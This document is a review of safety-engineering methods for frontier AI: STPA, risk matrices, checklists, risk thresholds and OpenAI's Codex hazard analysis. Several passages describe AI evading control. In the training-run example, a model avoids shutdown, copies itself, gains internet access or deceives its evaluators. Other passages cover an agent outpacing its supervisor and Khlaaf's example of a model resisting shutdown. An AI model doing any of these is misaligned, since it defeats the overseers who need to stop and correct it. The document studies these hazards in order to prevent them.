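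Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions by asking when each control action would lead to a hazard. The answer depends on context, since braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during takeoff. A control action can be unsafe because a controller fails to provide it, provides it in the wrong situation, provides it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete, but the analysis can still be incomplete because the analysts have to think of the situations in which each type would cause trouble.

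Analysts record an unsafe control action even if another safeguard should catch it. For example, pilots can brake by hand if the autobrake fails, but analysts still ask why it might fail.

The last step is to find the causes. The autobrake may have lost power, or a processing delay may have held up the command. A less obvious cause involves the anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes to prevent a skid. While it does this, the wheel speed signal may briefly reach zero, and the autobrake could then register the aircraft as already stopped and fail to brake. An engineer who looked only for broken parts could miss this problem, because the anti-skid function would be working correctly. Once the analysts know about it, they can add a requirement, such as a second source of information about the aircraft's speed.

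### Preparing a training run

Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AGI company use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) before training an unusually capable model, to find out whether the company is ready to control it. The system would include the model, the hardware and software for training it, and the people involved. The loss would be the model escaping human control. Hazards would include the model avoiding shutdown, copying itself or gaining internet access, and constraints would include physical barriers to access for the model and the staff.

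The controllers would be engineers, researchers and managers, along with automated mechanisms and perhaps other AI systems. They could shut the model down, and evaluations during training would give them feedback. The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to pausing the training run, next to the handbook's examples for the autobrake. (The examples for the training run are invented.)

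| Type | Autobrake | Pausing a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it | Staff let training continue after an evaluation finds a dangerous capability |
| Provided in the wrong situation | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Staff pause the run and its monitoring while a copy of the model is active elsewhere |
| Wrong time or order | Brakes too long after touchdown | Staff pause the run after the model has gained internet access |
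| Wrong duration | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed enough | Staff resume the run before anyone has found the cause |

The company might find several causes of the first problem. The evaluation team may have no authority to pause the run, so it has to persuade a manager who is under pressure to finish. The evaluation may also happen only once a week, or its results may go to someone who is on holiday. The company can fix all of these before training starts, which makes STPA a good match for the pre-training risk assessments that experts supported in the 2023 survey.

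Other causes are much harder to fix. Unlike the wheels that a speed sensor measures, a capable model might deceive the people who evaluate it, and Koessler and Schuett mention deception and manipulation as possible causes of several unsafe control actions at once. STPA allows for misleading feedback, and the analysts could require an evaluation that a deceptive model cannot pass, but the company would still have to work out how to meet that requirement. Koessler and Schuett therefore think that STPA is probably most helpful for controlling AI systems rather than aligning them with human goals.

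### The effort each technique takes

Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with bow ties and using STPA for complex issues, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA turned out to be much less costly than traditional methods. These claims are compatible because Leveson and Thomas compared STPA with fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and a version of FMEA, all of which can take more work than a simple bow tie.

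A larger control structure takes more work to analyse. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a single AI agent working inside a company and numbered at least 24 control actions. Checking each one for four types of unsafe control action raises at least 96 questions, each of which can have several answers or none.

Mylius replies that companies can begin with the hazards they worry about most and reuse much of the analysis later. He cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

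*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) advises including an expert facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. Few AI companies are likely to employ such a person, so a company may also need outside help.

Starting with bow ties is sensible advice, but issues that need STPA may not look complex on a bow tie. The company in the cyberattack example would see three controls in a row and might conclude that it was well protected. A better rule would be to use STPA whenever several important controls depend on the same people, software or information, even if the bow tie looks simple.

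STPA also produces no probabilities, so a company cannot compare its results directly with a numerical threshold. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is a fair defence of using STPA to find problems, but the company still needs another technique to decide which to fix first.

### Whether STPA finds more causes

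The strongest claims for STPA come from its inventor and her colleagues. Leveson (2003) reports that an early version of STPA was more comprehensive and complete than a fault tree analysis. Leveson and Thomas (2018) claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, and many more. They add that in some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. They refer readers to STPA workshop presentations for details of some of these comparisons.

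Koessler and Schuett call the advantage of STPA over more established techniques "still contested". Citing Rausand and Haugen (2020), they say that STPA may find different causes, not additional ones. Suppose STPA finds 30 causes and another technique finds 20, 15 of which STPA also finds. STPA has found more, but a company that used only STPA would miss five. If Rausand and Haugen are right, companies should use STPA alongside other techniques, not in place of them.

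Better evidence appeared a year after the review. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA experts, along with experts from other bodies including the European and Brazilian aviation regulators and NASA, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed with standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with problems that had occurred in operation and that neither group had known about. The participants had found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

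This test is more convincing than a comparison by the method's inventor, because the participants were regulators' experts and the flaws were real. However, people who re-examine a system may find new flaws whatever method they use. A fairer test would give another team the same amount of time with the standard methods, but the project plan did not include one. Many of the favourable findings also came from surveys of the participants. For example, most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with automation and human factors in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practices, but they already knew what those problems were.

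Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project did not apply STPA to a full certification. The report is also not fully independent, since Thomas co-wrote the handbook. He co-wrote the account of the Google pilot too, so much of the favourable evidence involves him.

*Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) contains guidance on STPA from a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. This shows that specialists outside Leveson's group think the method is worth using, though it doesn't show that STPA finds more causes than a bow tie.

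### STPA and frontier AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI systems. They count any disregard or violation of someone's values as a loss, so an analysis can cover unfair treatment as well as physical harm. This scope is broader than the catastrophic risks Koessler and Schuett had in mind, but the steps are the same.

Other researchers have focused on loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out control actions with the wrong timing or duration, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. If an agent takes one action a second and its supervisor needs ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent can take 600 more actions before anyone stops it. A bow tie diagram would show the supervisor as a control, but usually not the delay.

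*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to examine the hazard that a model's safeguards no longer match its capabilities. It sets two constraints. First, safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities. Second, if they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This analysis is a useful addition to a bow tie, which a team may draw once and leave unchanged while the model improves. But a company can meet the second constraint only if its evaluations reveal the model's real capabilities.

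Mylius applied STPA to a described scenario, rather than a real company's system, in which a company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. He found that STPA could identify technical, human and organisational causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. He did not claim that only STPA could find them, and another systematic technique might have done as well. He started from an existing sketch of an argument that such an agent would be safe. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is not surprising that a more detailed analysis added to it.

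People apply STPA in somewhat different ways. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, while Mylius started from a list of 18 and analysed one. Koessler and Schuett listed the lack of a standardised approach among STPA's limitations. Industry standards for STPA exist, and participants in the FAA project reviewed several, but Mylius thinks people should try the method on more kinds of risk before standardising its use for frontier AI.

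When Mylius wrote in 2025, the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He recommends that companies without such a method run a small pilot, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, using information from staff who know the system. They would compare the results with the hazards the company had already identified and record how long the work took. This would test STPA on a real system, but the company would also have to apply its usual methods a second time to find out whether any improvement came from STPA or from the extra attention.

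## Techniques for judging whether a risk is acceptable

The AGI company in the running example has examined its risks and safeguards and must now decide which risks are acceptable. For this step, Koessler and Schuett chose risk matrices, which rank a company's risks on one grid, and checklists, which employees can use for the many small decisions that risk managers don't see.

### How a risk matrix works

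To make a risk matrix, a company writes one scale for consequence and another for likelihood, usually with three to five points each. The consequence scale can use numbers, such as deaths or costs, or words, such as "minor" and "major". The likelihood scale must specify a time period, because many unlikely events become likely over a long enough period. The company then assigns a priority to each cell in the grid and sets decision rules for the priorities.

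The matrix below has five priorities, from I (highest) to V. (Two of the cells follow suggestions by Koessler and Schuett, and the rest are invented.)

| Likelihood within a year | Minor | Moderate | Major | Catastrophic | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | IV | III | II | I | I |
| Probable | V | IV | III | I | I |
| Occasional | V | IV | III | II | I |
| Remote | V | V | IV | III | II |
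| Improbable | V | V | V | IV | III |

For example, the company could decide not to release a model while any of its risks has priority I, and to ask the board about any risk with priority II.

Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a "global" category to Heidy Khlaaf's matrix for AI, whose top category, "catastrophic", can mean a single death. Without the extra category, one death and several million deaths would get the same rating.

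They also suggest giving more weight to consequence than to likelihood, since the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is so uncertain. In the table, an occasional global risk has priority I, while a frequent major risk has priority II. A symmetrical matrix would give both the same priority, because each combines a top rating with a middle one.

If a company cannot estimate likelihood at all, it can rate vulnerability instead. This rating depends mainly on whether the company has controls against the threat and whether they work, which it can study with a bow tie diagram or STPA. It can also reflect how quickly the harm would develop and whether someone would be causing it on purpose. This approach is practical because a company can check its own controls more easily than it can predict a catastrophe. But leaving out likelihood can distort priorities. Suppose a company has no defence against two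 equally harmful threats, one with a one in ten chance of arising this year and the other with a one in a million chance. The matrix would give both the same priority, even though the company has more reason to deal with the likelier one first.

The consequence scale also raises moral questions. Koessler and Schuett find it very hard to compare a number of deaths with lasting environmental damage, or with a public that can no longer agree on basic facts. They suggest that companies could rate the sources of a catastrophe instead, such as users getting past a particular safeguard.

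Dividing a risk into parts can change its rating. If a cyberattack has a 20% chance and the company splits it into four types of attack with a 5% chance each, all four may fall into a lower likelihood band and get lower priority, even though nothing has become safer. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail.

### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

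Risks can also end up in the wrong order when the company describes them consistently. Suppose risk X has a probability of 0.09 and would cause 900 casualties, while risk Y has a probability of 0.11 and would cause 110. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of casualties is the probability multiplied by the harm:

- X: 0.09 × 900 = 81
- Y: 0.11 × 110 = 12.1

By this measure, X is nearly seven times as bad as Y. Suppose the boundary between two likelihood bands is 0.10, and one severity band runs from 100 to 1,000 casualties. Both risks have the same severity rating, but Y has a higher likelihood rating, so Y ranks above X. The order depends on a difference in likelihood of only two percentage points, and the two groups of experts in the Cybench pilot disagreed by far more than that.

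Risks in the same cell can differ even more. If a cell covers probabilities from 0.10 to 1 and harms from 100 to 1,000 casualties, the expected number of casualties could be anything from 10 to 1,000.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are less frequent.

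A simple version of his argument appears in Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* Put frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.5 high. A risk that is high on both scales gets a high rating, a risk that is low on both gets a low rating, and the others get a medium rating. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. Then:

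- A risk with a severity of 0.10 has a frequency of 0.65. Its rating is medium, and its expected harm is 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.065.
- A risk with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40. Its rating is low, but its expected harm is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14.

With these numbers, every medium risk has a smaller expected harm than every low risk. Someone who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low risk would always choose wrongly, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

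Real risks don't follow such a neat formula, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe risks to be rarer in many situations, because organisations work to prevent the worst outcomes. They tested the argument on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of -0.81. The matrix still put infections with a higher calculated risk in the higher category, although the calculated risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. It produced a wrong ranking only when the researchers added made-up data points. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

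This is only modestly reassuring. The researchers placed their made-up points at middling frequencies, where the real data had a gap. The severity figures were also judgements, and the results depended heavily on them. The researchers rated HIV 1,000 times as severe as Epstein-Barr virus, but 90% of donors carried Epstein-Barr and only about one in a million carried HIV, so the calculated risk from Epstein-Barr was 900 times as high.

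### In defence of risk matrices

Matrices remain popular because they are quick. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, one advantage is that they help people direct attention to the most significant issues, where it does the most good. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix by itself. He argues that matrices are meant to give relative priorities, not precise measurements, and that it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list of ten. He advises organisations to define each risk and rating carefully, and to consider the costs and benefits of treatments separately. Talbot is a risk practitioner who also promotes software for building matrices.

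His reply works well for sorting a long list of risks, but less well for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because a risk just below a boundary may get no further attention.

Talbot adds the ratings for likelihood and consequence, and incorrectly writes that multiplying them would lead to the same priorities. Adding ranks a risk with ratings of 5 and 1 above a risk with ratings of 2 and 3, because the totals are 6 and 5. Multiplying reverses the order, because the products are 5 and 6.

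*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity, because they separate very small and very large hazards better. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. A matrix did not always help them more than a short text, but they understood it better when the labels grew with the quantities, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. This matters for the "global" category, which would look only slightly worse than "catastrophic" on a scale from 1 to 5.

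A company with reliable estimates of likelihood and severity could avoid this problem by multiplying them. AGI companies mostly lack such estimates, which is a good reason to use a matrix but also makes its errors harder to notice. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices and list several limitations, but not the kind of reversal that affects X and Y. A company that follows their advice should at least recheck every severe risk close to a boundary.

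### Checklists for frequent decisions

Most decisions at an AGI company are too small for a risk matrix. For decisions such as whether to publish a paper, start a project or change how a model is trained, Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists of yes-or-no or open questions. A checklist for publishing research might ask whether the paper would help someone misuse AI or put pressure on competitors to move faster. The checklist can include rules, such as consulting management if an answer is yes, or a risk team can review the completed forms. Privacy and environmental impact assessments often work like this.

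Checklists let every employee take part in evaluating risks, while the company still decides what they should consider. They become more useful as a company grows and makes more routine decisions. Koessler and Schuett encourage companies to start with existing checklists, including one that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022 for judging how a research project would affect existential risk.

Employees may find checklists annoying and tick the boxes without thinking. Koessler and Schuett advise keeping checklists short, explaining their purpose and monitoring whether people use them properly. Short lists of closed questions are also likely to miss risks that nobody has thought of. Open questions might catch more of these risks, but employees need more expertise to answer them well.

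A decision can also look acceptable by itself and still contribute to an unacceptable total. Suppose employees make 500 decisions a year, each of which adds a 0.01% chance of a serious incident. A reviewer might reasonably approve any one of them, but the chance of at least one incident during the year would be about 5%. The risk team therefore has to track the total as well as review individual forms.

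### The missing risk tolerance

Both techniques require the company to know how much risk it is prepared to bear. Anyone who gives a cell priority I, or writes a rule into a checklist, has already decided part of this, perhaps without noticing. Koessler and Schuett assume that the company has set its risk tolerance. They consider how to set it beyond the scope of their paper and list it as a question for further research. They also note that a company should use the results of risk assessments to set its tolerance, but needs a tolerance to judge those results.

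In 2024, Koessler and Schuett returned to the question of acceptable risk with Markus Anderljung, another GovAI researcher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes risk thresholds from the capability thresholds that AI companies had begun to adopt. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is an ability that would require additional safety measures if a model had it, such as carrying out most of a cyberattack by itself.

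Companies can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. But capability is only a rough proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. The computing power used in training is an even rougher proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to pick out models that need closer scrutiny.

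By June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, but companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept. (OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by capabilities.) At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

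### Limits in other industries

Regulators in older industries often set numerical limits. In this table, the figures for core damage and large radioactive releases come from Behrens and Özcan, and the others come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
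| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large radioactive release | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion per year |

Between the two British limits, operators have to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

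The Dutch limit becomes stricter faster than the number of deaths grows. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the maximum yearly probability is 10⁻⁵ / N², so an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely. Dutch regulators did not write this rule for AI, but for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, N would be one million and the limit would be 10⁻¹⁷ per year, or once in 100 quadrillion years. No company could show that it met this limit with today's methods.

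Copying a number from another industry is also arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators nevertheless seem to have copied existing limits. The maritime industry is an exception because it compared risks and benefits more systematically, using company revenue to estimate the benefits. That method would work poorly for AI if much of the benefit came from scientific advances that people could use freely.

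Regulators also have to decide what a limit covers. Rocket launches in the United States used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a combined limit of one in 10,000, about the same as the three added together. For AI, it matters whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each released a model that added just under one percentage point to the probability of a major cyberattack, each would meet a limit of one point, but together they could add almost ten.

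### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are useful because they concern harm itself, so a company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also think setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along.

The company could still produce an artificially low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. A regulator could ask the company to explain its reasoning in detail, for example in a safety case.

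Their main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and to inform decisions, but base those decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. As estimates improve, companies and regulators could rely more on risk thresholds.

To see how a risk limit can help set a capability threshold, suppose the AGI company decides that its model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack that blacks out a large city by more than 0.1 percentage points. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It expects 20 groups to attempt such an attack each year. Experts estimate that a model with basic hacking skills would raise each group's chance of success by 0.002 percentage points, and a model with advanced skills by 0.02. The total increases are roughly

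- 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 percentage points for basic skills
- 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 percentage points for advanced skills.

The company could release the model with basic skills, but would need additional safeguards to release it with advanced skills. If those safeguards removed 80% of the increase, the remaining 0.08 percentage points would be within the limit.

The result still depends on uncertain estimates. If 60 groups attempted an attack instead of 20, even basic skills would add 0.12 percentage points and exceed the limit. Using the estimate to set a capability threshold lets the company make it well before a release. Outsiders then have time to challenge it, and there is less pressure to reach a convenient answer, but the estimate itself is no more accurate.

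Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set such thresholds in the four industries they compared with AI, whereas AI companies mainly governed themselves.

### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Companies and regulators have since used capability thresholds more than risk thresholds. Under the EU AI Act's code of practice, published in 2025, developers define tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do. They choose the tiers themselves, and including risk estimates in the definitions is optional. This approach is close to the 2024 recommendation, except that developers can set a capability threshold without first saying how much risk they would accept.

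Company frameworks have a similar weakness, since the Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

If the company in the blackout example had set a capability threshold but no risk limit, it might have added safeguards that removed half of the increase from advanced skills and judged that sufficient. The remaining increase would be 0.2 percentage points, twice what the company would have accepted had it set a limit beforehand.

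## Other safety engineering papers on AI from 2022 and 2023

Staff at OpenAI applied safety engineering to large AI models before Koessler and Schuett did, carrying out a hazard analysis of one of the company's own models. Other researchers were asking AI developers what they thought of the older techniques. Only one of the four main papers from this period mentions safety cases, in a single sentence, although researchers at the University of York had published a method for writing safety cases for machine learning in 2021.

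### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

Codex was OpenAI's language model for writing computer code. The team that introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) included a hazard analysis, partly to encourage others to do the same for major research projects. Five members of that team later explained the method in more detail in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). They began by testing what Codex could do. Engineers who assess a conventional system already know roughly what it can do and how it might fail, but nobody knew this about language models.

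Codex could handle tasks with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It did poorly on programs that run several processes at once. It did best on problems within one function or module, and could not handle specifications for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

The team then looked for hazards from six sources, including how people might apply the model, its alignment with users' intentions, the product's design, and economic and environmental effects. They gave each hazard a number for severity and a letter for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Severity 1, catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability and irreversible environmental damage. Severity 2, critical, includes manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital, and errors with serious consequences for many people. Severities 3 and 4 cover less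 serious injuries and errors. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote their own definitions because the standard ones, such as the US military's, do not cover all the harms a language model can cause.

The combined rating determines what the company should do. A rating of 2B means the risk is unacceptable, and the company should stop operations and fix the problem immediately. A rating of 2C means the risk is undesirable, and upper management decides whether to accept it. The table summarises the three sample hazards in the paper.

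| Hazard | Rating before controls | Some of the controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on the number of requests | 3E |
| Codex writes code that contains social biases | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Code analysis tools, targeted training | 2C |

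The controls lower the risk ratings for bias and bugs from a level that is a reason to stop operations to one that leaves the decision to management. This depends entirely on the judgement that the controls make the harm occasional instead of probable. Khlaaf and colleagues say that how far each control reduces a risk is still an open question, so an outsider has little evidence to check that judgement against. A safety case would need an argument to support it.

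For the first hazard, limiting requests should make misuse less likely, but the likelihood was already in the lowest band. The table instead lowers the severity from catastrophic to major, although a weapon built despite the limits would be just as deadly. The initial rating of 1E also reflects Codex's limited capabilities at the time. If a better model raised the likelihood by two bands, to 1C, the hazard would become unacceptable. The team therefore recommended evaluating the model's capabilities continuously.

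Khlaaf and colleagues do not mention safety cases or assurance cases, but their paper contains some related ideas. They suggest choosing controls by the ALARP principle, which British nuclear regulators apply through safety cases. They also suggest that a product's documentation could explain whether anyone has certified the product for writing safety-critical code, for which domains, and on what evidence. Such an explanation would be a safety claim with a stated context and supporting evidence, though the paper includes it only as one item on a list of things to tell users.

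### Khlaaf's criticism of borrowed terms

Heidy Khlaaf, the paper's first author, had done this work at OpenAI. In March 2023 she published a broader critique, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), through Trail of Bits, a company that assesses software security. She argued that AI developers had adopted the vocabulary of safety and security without the methods behind it. A week later, Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced a new service for assessing AI systems, so the company had a commercial interest in persuading developers that existing assessments were inadequate.

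Her best example is red teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful outputs and later updating the model, which Khlaaf thinks would be more accurately called "boundary testing" or "stress testing". If a bank's red team steals customer records and nobody notices for a week, the bank learns that its monitoring has failed. Testers who get a language model to write malware learn something about the model, but not whether the company's staff would notice a customer doing the same. By the cybersecurity definition, the 98% of respondents who supported red teaming in the GovAI survey were supporting a different and narrower exercise.

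Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. Alignment, or making a system do what people want, is about meeting requirements, while safety is about preventing harm, including harm from a system that works as intended. For example, a model that helps a fraudster does what its user intends but causes harm. Alignment still matters to safety because Khlaaf also counts harm from failed attempts to meet the intended goal. A model that resisted being shut down would therefore also be a safety problem under her definition.

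Like Leveson and Thomas, Khlaaf objects that hardware techniques such as FMEA and fault trees treat failures as random. Software fails systematically, meaning the cause remains until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. Machine learning adds another difficulty because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so they cannot infer its behaviour from the design. Methods such as formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, therefore do not carry over to machine learning.

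### Assessment within a defined operating context

Khlaaf's proposed remedy is to assess a general-purpose AI model separately for each intended use. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose developers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than flying vehicles in general.

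She divides the operating context into five categories: the application, the people involved, the places where a problem could enter the system, protected characteristics such as race, and assets such as data and money. Assessors go through the categories looking for hazards and rate what they find on a matrix based on the one for Codex. They then choose mitigations, rate the hazards again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. In one sample entry, the application is health, the problem enters through the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard, rated 2B, is that a model for detecting skin cancer misses tumours in patients who are not white.

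This procedure addresses a weakness that Khlaaf saw in the Codex paper, whose hazard sources were too general to guide a systematic search. But it could take a great deal of work. Her lists contain 17 applications, eight kinds of people, six entry points, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, not counting subdivisions. For one application, that makes

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384

combinations. No team would examine every one, so the assessors still have to judge which ones matter. They also have to estimate likelihoods, a problem that Khlaaf leaves to future research.

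Khlaaf uses "assurance" to mean building confidence, with claims that someone can justify, that a system has adequately addressed its safety risks. This is close to the purpose of a safety case, but she mentions safety cases only once in the main text, where she writes that other techniques, such as STPA "or safety-cases", are "additionally necessary" for analysing emergent behaviour and the complex interactions between parts of a system. She refers readers to a 2010 paper by Bloomfield and Bishop on safety and assurance cases, but does not explain what a safety case for an AI system would contain. Her operating context would still supply the conditions under which the safety claim holds, one of the four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues later listed.

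Trail of Bits submitted comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency that had asked whether accountability practices could have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Trail of Bits answered in *ToB NTIA Comments* that such practices could do so only by assessing claims that developers had already specified, and by providing arguments about a system's risks and how its parts contribute to trustworthiness.

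### What practitioners said about FMEA and STPA

Khlaaf criticised AI developers for using safety techniques badly. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked people in the industry whether they would want to use such techniques. They interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022: 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. All the interviewees worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination, so the study was not mainly about catastrophes. Four of its seven authors were affiliated with Google.

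Most interviews lasted about an hour. Participants first described how they managed risks, then heard a five-minute introduction to each technique and discussed it for ten minutes. The introductions used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer alternated which of the two came first. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and Rismani and colleagues present the results as first impressions.

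Participants from four of the six companies said that they had formal ethics review teams or programmes, but coverage was patchy where review was optional. Research teams were rewarded for publishing and product teams for launching products, so risk work could look like an obstacle to either goal. Participants strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would give their work useful structure. Many liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, whereas FMEA does not prompt a team to think about how people interact with the system.

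Participants were less sure that their companies would adopt either technique. One product manager said the processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and would require hiring a new type of person. Participants were more familiar with processes like FMEA and wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. This was reasonable, since much of the favourable evidence came from STPA's inventor and her colleagues.

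Participants also worried about likelihoods. One researcher said that you might not know whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. In FMEA, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. (Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale in reverse, which would give priority to failures that are easy to detect.) If a failure scores 8 for severity and 5 for detection, its total is 40 with a likelihood score of 1 and 360 with a score of 9, so uncertainty about likelihood alone could move it from the bottom of the list to the top.

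Some interview participants suggested applying FMEA to the stages of building a model, such as collecting and labelling data, or to the functions of a finished product. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection to FMEA, because a team can do it without measured failure rates. For example, it can ask how labelling might go wrong and what would follow, even if it can only guess how often that happens. The objection is much stronger for the model itself because, as one researcher pointed out, its functions have no clear boundaries.

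Several participants asked how either technique would work for a system with many possible applications or none in particular, such as a large language model. Rismani and colleagues had no answer and called for more research. Their paper does not mention safety cases. Two years later, in *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and two co-authors reported that STPA could detect potential sources of harm in both the development and operation of AI systems.

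### Dobbe and the authors concerned with catastrophic risk

One of those co-authors, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, had already argued for system safety on theoretical grounds in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because safety depends on how the parts of a system, including people and institutions, work together.

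Dobbe illustrates this with a 2018 accident in Arizona, when an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian while its driver was looking at a phone. American investigators identified the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers, and failure to address the complacency that automation can cause. A more accurate vision system might have prevented the accident, but would not have corrected those faults.

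Another of Dobbe's examples comes from the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud in a process that used a risk classification system. Many families went into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system's designers should have considered what a wrong classification would do to a family, which would have led them to require proper ways to contest a decision. Families would need these even if the classifier were more accurate, because wrongly flagging just 1% of a million honest families would still affect 10,000 of them.

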